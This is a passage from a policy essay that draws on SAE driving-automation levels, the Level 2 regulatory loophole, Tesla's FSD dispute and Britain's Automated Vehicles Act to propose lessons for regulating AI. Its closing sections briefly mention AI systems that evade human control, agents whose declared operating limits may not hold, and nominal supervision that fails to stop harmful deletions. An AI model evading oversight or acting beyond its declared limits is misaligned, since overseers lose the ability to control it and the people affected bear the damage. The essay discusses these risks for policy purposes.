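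In December 2021, Gonzalez (2021), who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether the beta trials endangered the public. The department's director replied in January that FSD was outside its autonomous-vehicle rules because it required a human operator, but promised to revisit that position. In late May, the DMV would not tell the Los Angeles Times what it had found or when it would finish the review.

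The California DMV had more success with Tesla's advertising, which it began investigating in May 2021. More than four and a half years later, on 16 December 2025, it found that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The decision concerned the product's marketing, not its automation level.

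Koopman expects remote supervision to widen the loophole. A company could remove the steering wheels from its robotaxis, have one person watch ten of them from an office, and still argue that the cars are Level 2 because a human is supervising them.

### Handing control back at Level 3

Level 3 doesn't require constant attention, but it relies on a person to resume driving at short notice. J3016 requires the system to alert the person early enough to respond, but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, thinks people may need 10 or 30 seconds, and sometimes longer. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds and 900 metres in 30. The person must also react to obvious mechanical faults, such as a broken suspension, even without an alert.

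Research on aviation gives good reason to doubt that people can do this well. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a commentary by researchers who study how people work with automation, criticises designers for automating whatever they can and leaving people with the remaining tasks. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine for long periods. They lose track of the situation and eventually lose some of their skill, but must still perform well in an emergency. The commentary is mainly about Level 2, but a Level 3 driver who is reading a book would know even less about what is happening on the road.

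In an earlier post, Koopman wrote that a safe Level 3 system must be fully responsible for safety while engaged, recognise almost every situation in which it needs help, and keep the car safe until the person responds. The second requirement is especially hard because machine-learning systems are bad at recognising situations that their training didn't cover. A system that met all three would be close to Level 4.

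Regulators can make the handover safer by limiting where it happens. SAE International reported that in June 2020 a United Nations forum passed the first rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which cover Europe and much of Asia. The rules initially applied to slow traffic, where a car can usually stop in its lane if nobody takes over. Koopman points out that the UN regulation never mentions the SAE levels, so a regulator can write rules for a Level 3 system by specifying the speed, the road and the required behaviour.

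Mark Fagan, a public-policy lecturer at Harvard, considers Level 3 the hardest level to regulate because policymakers must decide when the driver must intervene and who is responsible for a crash. In *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a May 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, he recommends minimizing the use of Level 3.

Many carmakers have avoided Level 3. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility attribute this partly to uncertainty about the handover between system and driver, and report that the industry now treats "Level 2+" as a final goal. J3016 prohibits this informal term, which describes Level 2 systems with extra abilities, such as turning at intersections. The driver of such a car remains responsible even when the system does nearly all the driving. A company that moved to Level 3 would give its customers more freedom but might have to accept more of the blame.

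### American rules in 2026

Federal crash-reporting duties also depend on the level. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems, its term for Levels 3 to 5. A revised order that took effect in June 2025 kept this structure but eased some of the duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. An NHTSA paperwork filing shows that companies still have additional reporting duties for vehicles with automated driving systems.

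The resulting data make it hard to compare levels. NHTSA acknowledges that companies reported some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and some automated driving systems as Level 2. Koopman adds that the data don't include the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate reliable crash rates from them. A system whose maker has to report more kinds of crashes will also appear to crash more often.

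Level 2 systems are still subject to safety investigations. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. Systems in a low tier can therefore still be subject to oversight, but an investigation after a crash can't replace a duty to test the system beforehand.

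For fully automated vehicles, NHTSA is removing rules that assume a human driver. In June it moved to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). A month later, the government was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

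One planned rule, listed by the White House budget office (OMB), would start by asking the public how to assess these vehicles' safety. NHTSA expects this to lead to objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills that account for the areas where the system is the only driver. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the vehicle operates safely. Both proposals would require evidence of how well a vehicle drives, which its automation level can't provide.

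### Did the levels shape the cars?

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project, argues in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that the levels influenced what companies built, how governments regulated it and what the public believed. He thinks they also played a small but real role in deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Templeton objects to defining a car by what the human does, which he compares to defining early cars by the role of the horse. His more serious complaint is that numbering the levels implies that companies improve driver assistance step by step until the car drives itself. In his view, driver assistance and self-driving are different technologies. Most companies outside the car industry built self-driving systems without first building driver assistance. The first automated vehicle on sale was a slow shuttle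 that would count as Level 4, and it came before Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot.

If people believe the levels are a progression, a Tesla owner may think the car can almost drive itself and stop paying attention. Others may hear about a fatal Autopilot crash and conclude that Waymo's cars are dangerous. Templeton would move Levels 0 to 2 into a separate document and replace the remaining levels with a list of operating domains, such as highways, fast city streets and slow city streets.

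The evidence that the levels caused all this is fairly weak. As Templeton says, carmakers liked the progression because it suggested that their existing work was on the right track, so they might have built the same products without it. He also blames much of the public confusion on the companies' own messages. And the exemption for driver assistance is older than the levels. Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011, and carmakers made sure it did not cover their driver-assistance systems. Later lawmakers could use J3016's levels as a convenient label for an exemption the industry already wanted.

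Defenders of the standard reply that engineers and lawmakers need a common vocabulary. Reason Foundation's *Preparing your State Today* recommends that states adopt J3016 for this purpose because it is the consensus standard. This is a good argument for using J3016's definitions, because if each state defined "driver" and "autonomous" differently, a company might need a permit for a car in one state and not for the same car in the next. But agreeing on what Level 2 means doesn't settle which duties a Level 2 car should have.

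Smith offers a better defence of classification by intent in *Driving Automation Definitions*. He explains that a developer who announces a feature's level and operating domain makes a public promise about what the feature can do. A company that sells a Level 4 car can't then blame the passenger for failing to watch the road. But a company that chooses Level 2 promises much less, because the driver remains responsible. Holding companies to their promises therefore works poorly against those that understate a feature's level, though it works well against those that overstate it.

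### Alternatives to the SAE levels

Koopman (2022), in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, replaces the levels with four modes, based on what the person has to do.

| Mode | What the person does | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | drives, with help from the car | the driver, as in an ordinary car |
| Supervised automation | watches the road while the car keeps its lane and speed | the driver, unless the car is defective |
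| Autonomous operation | nothing | the vehicle's automation |
| Vehicle testing | supervises an immature system, with special training | the organisation running the test |

The testing mode is meant to close the loophole. If an ordinary driver can't be expected to cope with a system's mistakes, the car is a test vehicle, whatever its maker intends. Koopman would include most cars that turn at intersections while a driver supervises, although he admits this may be controversial. The modes also make it clearer when a driver is at fault. If a car suddenly swerves into oncoming traffic when it should be keeping its lane, it probably has a defect, and the driver shouldn't take the blame.

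One entry in the table needs more work because software can't pay damages or appear in court. A law would have to name the company responsible for an autonomous vehicle.

In June 2024, Koopman proposed a smaller change that would fit the bills already before legislatures. It would define Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also take the car from one road to another, through an intersection or an interchange, and regulate it together with Level 3. An inspector could check this by watching the car drive, without asking what its maker intends. The definition leaves out cars that only follow their lane, which can still hit a stopped vehicle. Lawyers would also argue about what counts as a different road, but they would at least be arguing about something people can observe.

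Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own legal test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment is in control and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The result depends on the place and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

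The Act requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle needs a person on standby, that person, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. The vehicle must give the user-in-charge enough time to take over and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. If the vehicle doesn't need a person on standby, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

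The British test still includes the maker's intention, but intention alone isn't enough to get a vehicle authorised. A company can stay outside the authorisation scheme by calling its product driver assistance. The Act partly addresses this by making it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. A company would then have to describe its product to customers much as it does to the regulator. In 2025 the government was aiming to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well this will work.

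### Which lessons apply to AI

California's experience with Tesla is a strong argument against letting a company choose its tier by stating an intention. The American laws on frontier AI cover models designed for generality, so a developer could argue that it had designed a broadly capable model for lawyers alone. Under the MAIAM scheme, a declared purpose can never lower a system's tier, which would prevent this. AI regulators also have an advantage over car regulators, because testers can measure, however imperfectly, whether a model helps people make a weapon, while no test can establish a car's SAE level.

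Permissions are more vulnerable to something like the Level 2 loophole. Suppose a law exempted AI agents that work under human supervision. The company with the administrator agent could ask an employee to watch it along with 20 other agents, and call the agent supervised. A regulator would need to check whether that employee can stop a deletion before it happens.

The second lesson is to avoid using a vocabulary as a safety scale. A law that simply added duties at each level of AGI would make this mistake. The lesson applies less to dangerous-capability thresholds, because developers choose them to mark an increase in risk.

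A law that uses another organization's definitions must also specify which version it means. In California, the case for regulating Tesla was weaker because an old edition of J3016 lacked one sentence. AI definitions change even faster. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for automated research twice within six months. A legislature could put its own definition in the statute, as Britain did, and give a regulator the power to update it.

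Operating domains should transfer well to AI systems with a specific job. The owner of the administrator agent could declare that it works only on certain servers, deletes only files with a recent backup, and never creates accounts. The software should then enforce those limits. Koopman argues that a car should refuse to drive itself outside its domain, because drivers can't judge exactly when haze becomes fog or a lane marking is too faded. An employee likewise can't judge exactly when a routine clean-up of old files has become risky.

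A system's declared operating conditions may not hold. Anthropic, for example, found that its supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet. An assessor should therefore try to make the system operate outside its declared conditions before relying on them.

The fourth lesson, to assign responsibility to a named role, also applies to AI. Whoever grants the administrator agent access should be responsible for it, and the developer that maintains the safeguards should be responsible for the public version in the two-version release. But the person in the role must be able to do the job. Koopman warns about designs that keep a human involved mainly to take the blame. An employee who must approve 500 actions a day is much like a driver who must catch the thousandth stop sign. Britain's approach is fairer because the person's responsibility depends on the vehicle giving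 enough warning.

### Where the analogy fails

Driving is one task with well-known harms. Police and insurers have recorded crashes for decades, so a regulator can ask whether an automated car is safer than a careful human driver on the same roads. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or for AI systems that evade human control, and "as safe as a careful human" isn't a useful standard for a system that explains how to make a virus.

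A general model also has no fixed operating conditions. It might help with a tax return and a medical diagnosis in the same hour, and a customer could connect it to a bank's computers the next day. The customer can declare an operating domain for the resulting system, but the developer can't declare one for every use of the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't enforce one either.

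The driving levels also assume that the person in the car wants to avoid a crash. This is usually true, so giving that person more control can make the car safer. But the user of an AI system may be the source of the danger, such as a biologist who uses the design tool to make a weapon, and giving that user more control does not make anyone safer.

Finally, a car in trouble can usually pull over. Levels 4 and 5 depend on this because the system must be able to reach a safe state without help. An administrator agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company with two incomplete copies, so its owner has to plan a safe way to stop before the work begins. A chatbot that has already given someone instructions for a weapon has no safe state to reach.
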